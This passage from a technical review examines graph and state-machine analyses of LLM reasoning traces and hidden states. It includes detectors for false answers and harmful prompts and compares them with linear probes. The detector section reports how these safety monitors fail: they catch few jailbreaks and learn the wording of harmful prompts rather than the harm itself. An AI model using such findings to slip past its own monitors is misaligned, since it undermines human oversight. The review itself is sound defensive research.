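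If a base model wrote 10 lines and a reasoning model wrote 100, and both chose their nodes at random, 17% of the base model's graphs and almost 100% of the reasoning model's would contain a cycle. Length could also explain why harder problems produce more cycles, since their solutions are usually longer.

Chance can also produce several revisits to the same node. With 200 equally likely nodes, a random trace needs about 290 steps to have a 50% chance of revisiting some node at least five times. If a solution uses only 20 of the nodes, about 50 steps are enough. Real solutions are probably closer to the second case, because a problem about buying apples needs only a few kinds of calculation.

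Diameter also tends to increase with trace length. In a path that never revisits a node, the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths, which runs from the first step to the last. If all edges have the same length, a 50-step path has about 12 times the diameter of a 5-step path. Revisits create shortcuts that reduce the diameter, but a longer trace still has more opportunities to reach distant nodes.

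The reasoning model does write "Wait" and recheck its calculations, so the cycles may reflect real behavior. But this rechecking is visible in the text, and counting lines might distinguish the two models as well as the graph does. To test whether the graph adds information, researchers could pair solutions with the same number of lines and check whether the reasoning model still revisits nodes more often.

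The cycle count also barely reflects the order of the steps. It depends on how often the trace visits its most common node, so shuffling the steps would change it only by creating or removing immediate repetitions. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a model went back to correct itself.

### One set of nodes for several models

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025), from the same Tokyo laboratory, makes graphs from different models comparable by giving them a shared set of nodes. It uses sentence embeddings instead of hidden states, and clusters the sentences from all the models together into 2,000 nodes. The graphs therefore describe what the models wrote rather than their internal states.

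Matsutani and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions from a stronger model, as in distillation. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is correct. For each problem, every model produced 256 responses, which the researchers combined into one graph.

To measure how evenly a model used its nodes, they ranked the nodes by number of visits and fitted the line

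log₁₀ X(R) = a − βR

where X(R) is the share of visits that go to the node of rank R. A larger β means that visits are concentrated in fewer nodes. If β were 0.01, visits would fall tenfold every 100 ranks. Reinforcement learning multiplied β by about 2.5, which in this example would mean a tenfold fall every 40 ranks. Fine-tuning reduced it to about a third, or a tenfold fall every 300 ranks.

Reinforcement learning therefore concentrated the text in a few common kinds of step, while fine-tuning spread it over many. The overall pattern held when the researchers changed the number of clusters, the distance measure or the embedding model. It may still depend on length, because 256 long responses contain more sentences than 256 short ones and so can reach more nodes. The models also differed in their training data, so the training method may not be the only cause.

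Another result is evidence against the idea that cycles explain ability. Matsutani and colleagues counted the patterns of connection among groups of four nodes. Both kinds of training increased the share of patterns with cycles, and the final proportions were similar. Yet the fine-tuned models were far more accurate than those trained only with reinforcement learning. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that local structure alone cannot explain performance.

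Accuracy correlated more closely with the graphs' global structure. It was higher in models whose graphs had short routes between nodes, and lower in those whose nodes fell into separate communities. These are correlations across a few models, and a graph with more sentences may have more connections between communities because it has more edges.

### Does revisiting improve the answer?

Comparing different solutions to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* for ten reasoning models, with 16 solutions per question. They used 300 math questions and 198 science questions, and left out any question that a model always got right or always got wrong.

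For most of the models, longer solutions to the same question were less likely to be correct, as were solutions with a larger share of text devoted to review (checking, restating or undoing earlier work). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in math, where its solutions with more review were more likely to be correct. The same was true of some DeepSeek models on easier questions.

These results are consistent with the comparison between base and reasoning models. A reasoning model can be better overall because it can recheck its work, even though the solutions with the most rechecking are often those in which it got stuck. But the results do mean that more cycles in a graph don't generally indicate a better solution.

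Feng and colleagues found a better predictor with a different kind of graph. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each trace and write out a graph in which nodes are individual steps and edges show how the steps depend on each other. Claude also marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is

FSF = number of failed steps / number of all steps

If a solution has 16 steps and 4 are abandoned, the fraction of abandoned steps is 0.25. A lower fraction correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models, in both math and science. The fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than length or the share of review did.

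Feng and colleagues also generated 64 solutions for each question and selected the one with the lowest fraction. This improved accuracy by up to 10% on the 2025 AIME, more than selecting by length or review did. In another experiment, they removed failed attempts from incorrect traces and let the model continue, which also improved accuracy. Failed attempts therefore seem to influence what the model writes afterwards.

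Minegishi and colleagues' graphs don't separate failed attempts from successful ones, because steps from both can share a node. The failed-step fraction captures this difference, but it relies on another language model's analysis of the text rather than on hidden states.

### Persistent homology

The graphs of Minegishi and colleagues depend on a fixed number of clusters. Persistent homology, a method from topology, avoids this choice by examining the data at every scale. It connects any two points within a distance ε of each other and records how the resulting shape changes as ε increases from zero.

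It tracks connected components first. For example, the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8 and 1.9 start as six components. At a threshold of 0.1, the two closest pairs join, leaving four. At a threshold of 0.2, the values 0.9 and 1.1 join, leaving three. Those three remain until the threshold reaches 0.7, when they merge into one. Three components last over a wider range of thresholds than six or four, which suggests that the data have three groups.

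The method also tracks loops. For example, suppose four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. When ε reaches 1, the sides connect and form a loop. When ε reaches about 1.41, the diagonals connect too, and the loop disappears because triangles fill the square. The loop's birth is at 1, its death is at about 1.41, and its lifetime is the difference, about 0.41. Features with long lifetimes are less likely to result from small irregularities in the data.

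A loop in this sense depends on the positions of the vectors, while a cycle in a reasoning graph depends on the path. A trace that goes from A to B and back to A contains a cycle but no loop, because two points cannot form one. Four steps at the corners of a square form a loop even if the trace visits each corner only once.

Tan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 180 AIME problems from 2020 to 2025, with one trace per problem from each of eight models. They measured a trace's quality by how closely its steps matched a solution from human experts. They aligned the two sequences of steps with the Smith–Waterman algorithm, a method from biology for comparing molecular sequences. They then used linear regression to test how well each set of measures predicted the alignment score.

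| Measures | Average variance explained | After adjustment for the number of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Six graph measures | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 28 measures from persistent homology | 23.6% | 11.2% |

The adjustment is important because any additional measure can fit some of the noise. With 180 traces, six random measures would explain about 3% of the variance on average. The 28 topological measures include three that duplicate information in the others, and 25 random measures would explain about 14%. The usual correction is

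adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

where R² is the share of variance explained, n is the number of traces and p is the number of measures. For persistent homology, this gives 1 − 0.764 × 179/154, or 11.2%. After the adjustment, persistent homology was still ahead in seven of the eight models.

With the traces from all eight models combined, the graph measures explained 3.4% of the variance and persistent homology explained 8.5%. Both sets of measures leave out most of what makes a trace resemble an expert's solution.

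The comparison was also biased against the graph measures. Tan and colleagues clustered each trace separately, so a trace of up to 200 steps would normally have no revisits, which makes the cycle count and the small-world index useless. Persistent homology had an advantage that has little to do with shape. One of its measures, the number of components at the start, equals the number of steps, so the regression could use the length of the trace directly.

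The result provides little evidence about graphs of hidden states, because the vectors were sentence embeddings. The alignment score used the same embeddings, so it measures similarity of wording and meaning, and a correct solution that uses an unusual approach could score poorly. Tan and colleagues do show that the standard graph measures, applied to text in this way, predict quality poorly.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy was higher when the reasoning had a more complex shape. It compares three ways of prompting a model: a single chain of reasoning, a tree that explores several branches, and a graph in which branches can merge. On GSM8K, the chain, tree and graph had accuracies of 67.0%, 75.5% and 79.0%, and averaged 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70 loops. The order was the same on two other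 datasets.

The prompting methods make this result difficult to interpret. A tree or graph of attempts contains more steps than a single chain, and Li and colleagues also added information to each step's vector about its place in the structure. Both choices should produce more components and loops. Among successful attempts, the path that led to the final answer tended to have a simpler shape, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that good solutions contain fewer abandoned steps.

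### Markov models of reasoning steps

Another approach treats reasoning as a sequence of a few general states, such as describing the problem or comparing the options. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used five states to describe solutions from Gemma 2B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5 7B. The questions involved math, common sense and combining facts from several sources.

Its vectors for reasoning steps are spectral, which means that they consist of eigenvalues. If X(t) is a matrix with one row for each token vector in step t, the method calculates

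G(t) = G(t − 1) + X(t)ᵀ X(t)

and keeps the 64 largest eigenvalues of G(t). These numbers describe how much the token vectors extend along each of their main directions. K-means then sorts the steps into five states, and counts of successive states give the transition probabilities.

This vector can be identical for two steps on unrelated subjects, because it doesn't record which way the hidden states point, and direction carries much of their meaning. For example, if the first step has two tokens with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. They would be the same if the vectors were (0, 2) and (1, 0), although each token would then point in a different direction.

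Suppose the second and third steps repeat the first exactly. The eigenvalues become 8 and 2, and then 12 and 3. They grow because the matrix adds up everything so far, and no later step can reduce them. K-means compares the size of these numbers, so it could put the three identical steps into different states. The states may depend more on how much text the model has written than on what it is doing.

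The published evidence does not rule out the possibility that the states reflect only the amount of text. The researchers named the states after reading the steps in each one, and used each state's average position in the solutions to support the names. But states based only on the amount of text would also appear in a regular order and produce similar clusters for different subjects. The researchers interpret that similarity as a sign that the method is robust.

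The states' names do not fit their order especially well. The most common path supposedly runs from describing the scenario to evaluating the options to synthesizing the answer. But in the researchers' ranking for the Llama model, "scenario description" comes fourth of the five states and "answer synthesis" comes third. A better test would check whether the same states appear when using each step's own matrix instead of the running total.

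*How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) keeps the cumulative vectors, with seven states, and adds a measure of how much each step changes inside the model. For each pair of neighboring layers, it compares the similarities among the step's tokens. The comparison, called centered kernel alignment or CKA, gives 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same in both layers. The step's "energy" is the total change:

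E = Σ [1 − CKA(layer l, layer l + 1)]

Energy differed between states, but the pattern varied by model. In the examples shown, the final state had the lowest energy for Phi-4-mini on GSM8K and the highest for Gemma-3-4B on questions that require several facts. In some states, solutions with wrong answers tended to have lower energy, but this correlation does not establish whether low energy contributes to the mistakes.

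The study also used these measures to detect wrong answers. Its classifier combined 12 measures of energy and states with the number of tokens in the solution. Its F1 score was higher than that of the token count alone in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, equal in three and lower in three. The advantage exceeded 0.02 in only two cases, both with Gemma-3-4B (0.29 against 0.20 on GSM8K, and 0.75 against 0.69 on MATH).

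## Can transition graphs detect false or unsafe outputs?

Transition graphs can flag some false and unsafe outputs, but it is doubtful how much the transitions contribute. The detectors often do well on text that resembles their training data but much worse when the topic or wording changes. Simple classifiers that use the hidden states directly, without a graph, are strong baselines.

### State machines from recurrent networks

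The idea comes from research on recurrent neural networks, a common design for processing text before transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a state vector, which it updates by a fixed rule:

new state = g(old state, next symbol)

A finite-state machine works in the same way but has a limited number of states. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s by switching state only when it reads a 1. If a trained network solves this task, its state vectors might fall into groups that each correspond to one of these two states.

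In 1996, Omlin and Giles looked for such machines by dividing the space of state vectors into a grid and recording which cell followed which. Their networks had only 8 hidden values. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav point out that the method does not scale to larger networks. They also object that grids and k-means both fix the groups in advance and cannot detect when a group is too coarse.

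Weiss and colleagues' own method starts with all state vectors in a single group and splits it only when necessary. A learning algorithm proposes a machine, and the program compares it with the current grouping. If the two classify a string differently, the program runs the string through the network. The network's output shows whether the proposed machine is wrong or one group contains vectors that behave differently. In the second case, the program splits the group. With this method, they found strings that some networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their training and test data.

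Ordinary language is harder, partly because many possible transitions never occur in the data. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) found that these gaps greatly reduced the accuracy of the extracted automata. A complete automaton needs a rule for every pair of state and token, so 250 states and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would require 8 million rules. Detectors for language models therefore tend to use Markov chains, which record how often one state follows another and ignore which token caused the transition.

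### Why a transformer is a poorer fit

A recurrent network computes its next state from one new token and a state vector of fixed length. A transformer's next step can depend on the vectors of all earlier tokens, so the relevant information grows with the text. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this information amounts to about 131 million numbers after 1,000 tokens. A node's label is therefore a much rougher summary for a transformer than for a recurrent network.

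Small transformers can behave like finite-state machines. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) trained one-layer transformers on simple artificial languages and applied an extended version of Weiss and colleagues' method to the vectors just before unembedding. For five languages, they recovered the correct machine from all three transformers trained on that language.

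The method failed on the task of detecting whether a string has an odd number of ones. The transformers had trained on strings of 32 symbols and solved the task only for shorter strings. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines matched the transformers' output only about half the time. A small machine can summarize a transformer that has learned a task simple enough for such a machine, but writing ordinary text is too complex for one.

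*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) avoids the problem by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracting an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to the recurrent network's vectors, not the transformer's.

### How a detector scores a path

Most detectors of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Run the language model on labeled texts, such as true and false answers, and use PCA to shorten the hidden states.
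2. Assign each shortened vector to a node, which this literature calls an abstract state, with a grid, k-means or a Gaussian mixture.
3. Count the moves between states to estimate transition probabilities.
4. Attach the labels to the states, for example as the share of each state's visits that come from false answers, or estimate separate transition probabilities for true and false answers.
5. Turn a new text into a path through the states and calculate its score.

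Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and every answer starts in A. The labeled answers give these probabilities, among others:

| Move | Probability in true answers | Probability in false answers |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B→C | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A→C | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C→B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A new answer follows the path A→B→C. Its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under the chain for true answers and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 under the chain for false ones, so the path is 7.5 times as likely if the answer is false. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability:

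P(false | path) = P(false) P(path | false) / [P(false) P(path | false) + P(true) P(path | true)]

The result is 88% if half of all answers are false, but 45% if only one in ten is, so the same path is weaker evidence in a model that rarely makes mistakes.

The path A→C→B visits the same three states, but its probability is 0.30 for true answers and 0.04 for false ones. A detector that averages the states' labels would give both paths the same score. A transition graph is worth building only if such differences in order improve the predictions.

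The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### LUNA and PoLLMgraph

Song and colleagues tested LUNA with Alpaca-7B, Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-13B on seven datasets. They looked for false or faulty answers, inputs altered to fool the model, and sentences rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's. They tried 180 combinations of settings, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the model and task. The best settings reached 0.65 to 0.90, with the highest score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

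These figures overstate how well the method works. The averages include only settings whose transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal texts. For Alpaca on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, only 20% of settings showed a significant difference. The best HumanEval score is also likely due in part to luck, because it is the highest of many scores on a small dataset.

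LUNA uses transition probabilities to detect altered inputs and unusual styles. To detect false answers, it averages the labels of the visited states, so the order of the states has no effect. The best AUROC for Alpaca on TruthfulQA was 0.71, and a grid of 125 cells did as well as a mixture of 600 Gaussians.

PoLLMgraph, the method of Zhu and colleagues, scores whole paths. They tested it on four 13-billion-parameter models from the Llama family, using TruthfulQA and 10,000 questions from HaluEval, another collection of true and false answers. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model labeled the models' answers, so the detector was trained to predict GPT-3's labels.

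One version uses two Markov chains, as in the example. The other uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the visible states as noisy signs of a second, unseen set of states. Each unseen state has a probability of producing each visible state and of leading to each of the other unseen states. A fitting algorithm estimates these probabilities from the observed paths. Zhu and colleagues then find the most likely sequence of unseen states for each labeled answer and count how often each unseen state occurs in true and false answers.

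| Detector | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the last token | 0.62–0.67 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Small neural network on the last token | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Markov chains, grid | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Markov chains, Gaussian mixture | 0.71–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
| Hidden Markov model, grid | 0.84–0.87 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Hidden Markov model, Gaussian mixture | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.74 |

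The ranges cover the four models. Zhu and colleagues attribute PoLLMgraph's advantage to its use of changes over time. The table supports this only modestly, because the Markov chains, which use the order of the states, barely beat the simple classifiers on HaluEval.

The hidden Markov model did much better, but it ignores order when it makes a prediction. To simplify the calculation, Zhu and colleagues assume that each unseen state depends only on whether the answer is true or false, and not on the state before it. The score for a label y is then

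P(y) × Π Σ P(s | y) P(o | s)

where the product runs over the tokens, the sum runs over the unseen states s, and o is a token's visible state. Shuffling the tokens' states would not change the result. In the three-state example, A→B→C and A→C→B would again receive the same score. Transitions still affect training, because they help to determine what each unseen state represents, but the best scores in the table are not evidence that a false answer follows a distinctive path.

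Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In every combination of model and task they tested, the five best settings all used ordinary Markov chains. The two studies share authors, and both used TruthfulQA with Alpaca and Llama 2 models, so a hidden Markov model's success probably depends on how researchers attach labels and calculate scores.

PoLLMgraph's tests also put the simple classifiers at a disadvantage. The classifiers had little training data and read only the last token's hidden state at the last layer, while PoLLMgraph used every token of the answer. With 82 labeled answers for Alpaca on TruthfulQA, the small neural network scored 0.67 and PoLLMgraph scored 0.85. With 75% of the dataset for training, the scores were 0.84 and 0.89. PoLLMgraph's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs few labels.

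### ReGA and unsafe requests

In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) apply transition graphs to harmful requests and responses. They argue that earlier detectors needed too many states because those detectors were built to represent everything in the hidden states. To look for directions related to safety, ReGA applies PCA to the middle-layer hidden states of 256 safe prompts from Alpaca's training data and 64 harmful ones from AdvBench, each with and without a response. It keeps eight components and groups the results into 32 states with k-means.

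ReGA scores each state by the share of its training examples that are safe, and each transition by its probability in safe text, so unusual transitions get low scores. It adds the scores for the last few tokens (three by default) and flags the text if the total is below a threshold.

In one five-token example, the prompt asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The path stayed in state 8 for three tokens and then moved to state 24 for two. The state scores were 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12, and the transition scores were 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. The total was about 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA flagged the prompt.

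Across six models with about 7 billion parameters each, combining state and transition scores gave an average AUROC of 0.975 on new prompts from the same two datasets. State scores alone gave 0.920 and transition scores alone gave 0.865. This is better evidence that transitions help than LUNA or PoLLMgraph provides, although state scores alone were already perfect for Qwen.

ReGA also worked on some unfamiliar data, flagging 87% of harmful inputs from four other datasets and passing 97% of ordinary ones. It did much worse on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. It flagged 35% of these on average and only 14% in WildJailbreak, the most varied set. Detection also depended on the type of harm, with ReGA flagging 72% of requests for hate speech but only 36% of requests for advice that a model is not qualified to give.

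Building ReGA's graph took 42 seconds, and checking a prompt took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.86 seconds to have the language model judge the prompt itself. Like the other detectors in this section, ReGA needs access to hidden states, so people who can reach a model only through a chat window cannot use it.

Wei and colleagues report that ReGA caught 81% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a three-layer neural network trained on hidden states caught 56%, and a version of LUNA's approach caught 21%. Part of the gap between ReGA and the network may come from their thresholds, since the network also passed slightly more ordinary conversations (99%, against 97% for ReGA). Wei and colleagues did not test a linear classifier.

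### Would a linear probe do as well?

A linear probe is the simplest serious alternative. It multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. *Grounding Probes* (2026) puts the time for this calculation at under half a millisecond, once the hidden states are available. It also argues that a linear probe is easier to interpret than a neural network with several layers, which can compute the answer itself instead of reading what the hidden state already represents.

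In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared such a probe with 12 more complex classifiers, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, including TruthfulQA. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of the alternatives beat it.

Most of the signal came from the difference between the average hidden states of false and true answers. Projecting each hidden state onto this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction reduced detection to chance. Detection worked best in the middle layers of each model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also finds the signal there, whereas the classifiers that Zhu and colleagues tested used the last layer.

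The probe's 0.94 on TruthfulQA is not directly comparable with PoLLMgraph's 0.83 to 0.88, because Lee and colleagues used true and false answers supplied with the datasets, while Zhu and colleagues used answers the models generated. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, because the model assigned them enough probability to generate them. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to supplied answers.

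Their measurements suggest a weakness in clustering. The direction that separated true from false answers accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states. PCA and k-means can miss a difference that small, so a graph with few components or states could easily put most true and false answers in the same nodes. A linear probe avoids this because its direction is fitted to the true/false labels.

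A single hidden state may already contain much of the information that a path through the graph is supposed to add. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) points out that attention gathers information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. The paper still adds a sequence model to its token-by-token classifier, but that model's transitions are between labels such as "safe" and "start of a false passage", not between groups of hidden states.

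Other recent work also tracks changes over time without building a graph. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives each reasoning step two scores, one for whether the step introduces an error and one for whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that use tools, and scores the change in the hidden state after each tool result:

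δ = h(after) − h(before)

Its detector was trained on some groups of agent tasks and tested on a group left out of training. Using the change in the hidden state instead of its current value raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.847 for a Mistral model and from 0.850 to 0.917 for a model with 8 billion parameters. There was no gain for a 14-billion-parameter model, which was already near the maximum. Change over time can therefore be informative, but a detector can measure it without sorting the vectors into nodes.

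The missing experiment would compare three methods on the same layer, tokens and labels: a linear probe, a score that counts visits to each state, and a score that also uses transitions. If the transition score beat the visit-count score, that would show that the order of states matters. If it also beat the probe, there would be a practical reason to build the graph.

### Harm, or the wording of harmful prompts?

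A detector can succeed by recognizing the style of a dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on hidden states to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the familiar data.

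They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on Alpaca and AdvBench still flagged about three-quarters of the now harmless AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts, the classifiers correctly classified 83% to nearly 100% of them as harmless. The classifiers had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

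ReGA uses the same two datasets by default, and Zeming Wei is a lead author of both papers. Its method of choosing directions does little to prevent the problem, because PCA finds the largest differences among the prompts without using the safety labels. If one dataset consists mostly of commands and the other includes many questions, the top components may separate commands from questions. ReGA's high scores on HarmBench don't rule this out, since HarmBench's prompts are mostly commands too. ReGA correctly classified the harmless question "How to sing a song without drawing attention?" as safe and caught a jailbreak that shares a phrase with it, but one pair of examples is much weaker evidence than a full set of rewritten prompts.

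Topic also affects the detection of false answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained PoLLMgraph on TruthfulQA questions about subjects such as law and health and tested it on other categories, including misquotations and the paranormal, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. PoLLMgraph still outperformed the simple classifiers when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Trained on HaluEval and tested on TruthfulQA, the grid version scored 0.76 to 0.77, against 0.62 to 0.63 for logistic regression. Linear probes also have difficulty with a change of dataset. Lee and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false answers in one dataset was at right angles to the direction in another.

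Each model needs its own graph, because different models' hidden states have different coordinates and often different lengths. Wei and colleagues built a new graph for each of the six models, using the same settings. ReGA caught from 43% of HarmBench prompts for Koala to 100% for Qwen. Further training could also change a model's hidden states, as Zhu and colleagues warn, so its graph may need to be retested after every update.

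### What the states can explain

Inspecting a path can show which part of an answer triggered a detector, and a reader could then check that part. In one of LUNA's examples, Alpaca wrote that water vapor is denser than air, and at the word "denser" the path entered a state associated with false answers. A linear probe that scores every token can provide similar information, so a graph is not essential for this.

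The states can also help researchers find a detector's mistakes. PoLLMgraph flagged true answers about Napoleon's height and about eating watermelon seeds, but did not flag the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unusual combinations of words trigger false alarms. If so, some states represent how unfamiliar a text is, which often correlates with falsehood but is a different property.

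Wei and colleagues list interpretability as an advantage of ReGA over a neural network, but acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret its states directly. If a state has a safety score of 0.12, a user can infer that similar training examples were mostly harmful, but not what those examples had in common. They might share a dangerous subject, a verb such as "exploit" or the form of a command.

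Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing prompts that differ in only one of them. Testing whether a state affects the model's behavior requires an intervention, such as moving a hidden state from a "safe" node to a "harmful" one. LUNA, PoLLMgraph and ReGA only read hidden states, so they do not test this.

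## What changes when the nodes are neurons or learned features?

In a graph of clusters, each node holds whole hidden states. Other graphs use parts of the hidden state as nodes, either single coordinates, which some papers call neurons, or features, which are directions that a second network learns. A node can then stand for a single property, and in an attribution graph an edge estimates how much one part contributes to another. However, most feature graphs describe the second network, which only approximates the model.

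### The objection from superposition

Superposition, the overlapping storage of many properties in one vector, would let a model represent more properties than it has coordinates. The classic statement of the idea is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this view, a hidden state is a sum

h = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

where each f is the direction of one feature and s is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. A cluster of such sums captures a frequent combination of features, not a single ingredient.

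Suppose a model has three on-off features: the text is French, the word is a place, and the word is inside quotation marks. These have 2³ = 8 combinations, so the hidden states can form up to eight clusters. If each cluster is a node, one node might be accurately labeled "French place names in quotation marks", but no single node would stand for French, because French words would be spread across four of the eight clusters.

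Even if only a few features are active at once, their possible combinations far outnumber any practical set of clusters. With 1,000 features and at most three active, the formula in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives 166,667,501 combinations.

In three dimensions, the eight combinations of F, P and Q could be the corners of a cube. Superposition puts them in fewer dimensions. The three directions fit in a plane if they are 120 degrees apart:

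| Features on | Hidden state | Readings for F, P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| F | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| P | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Q | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| F and P | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| F and Q | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| P and Q | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Each reading is the projection of the hidden state onto one direction, with negative values set to zero. The readings identify the active features in every row except the last, where the three directions cancel out and give the same readings as when no features are active. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

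With many features, even the clusters may disappear. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the distribution of a sum of sparse variables looks more like a bell curve as more variables are added. The gaps between combinations of features would then fill in, and k-means would divide a continuous cloud of points.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the individual features. It is a small network that turns each hidden state into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

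f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of V are the learned feature directions. In a common version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f

where the second term penalizes the use of many features and λ sets the size of the penalty. By comparison, k-means rebuilds each vector from a single centroid. *Codebook Features* (2023) falls between the two, with a codebook in which a small fraction of the entries can be active at once.

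Researchers choose the number of learned features, much as they choose the number of clusters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the learned directions as candidate estimates of the model's features and distinguishes the autoencoder's width from the unknown number of real features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in a wide autoencoder can fail to ever activate. A better training recipe reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, but features that activate don't necessarily match anything in the model.

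### Do combinations matter too?

Defenders of clustering can reply that a model may need to represent particular combinations. Arithmetic provides a good argument for this. Suppose a unit adds up evidence from two numbers and activates when the total is positive. If g(x, y) is the total for x + y, then

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four pieces of evidence. A unit that activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must therefore also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

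*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and reports finding the intermediate step it calls for. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, one group of learned features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. So the combination mattered, but a learned feature could represent it as well as a cluster could.

Clusters are more useful when features form a curved shape. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* cites earlier work in which features for the days of the week form a circle. Seven clusters around that circle, each joined to its two nearest neighbors, would make a ring from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday. A list of the seven features would not show this order unless someone compared their directions.

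The better approach may depend on how the data cluster. In the model from *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025), some features identify the cluster an input belongs to, and others describe its position within that cluster. Both kinds are necessary when the data form many separate clusters. If the data instead form one large cluster with flat geometry, only position matters, so dividing them into groups adds nothing.

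### Graphs of neurons

A set of hidden states is a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Clustering groups the rows. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, instead connect the columns, a method they call graph probing. They describe the nodes as neurons, but the nodes are coordinates of the hidden state, 768 per layer in GPT-2. (The word more often refers to units inside the feed-forward block.)

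The weight of an edge is the Pearson correlation between two coordinates, i and j, as the model reads a text:

r(i, j) = Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)(hⱼ − mⱼ) / √[Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)² × Σ (hⱼ − mⱼ)²]

The sums run over the tokens, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the coordinates' averages over the text. The weight is 1 if the two coordinates always rise and fall in proportion, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises.

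Zheng and colleagues built one graph for each of about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. They trained simple probes to predict the model's perplexity on each text from the graph's correlations, and compared them with probes that received activations instead. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained on new texts.

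| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, small network | Graph, linear probe | Graph, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
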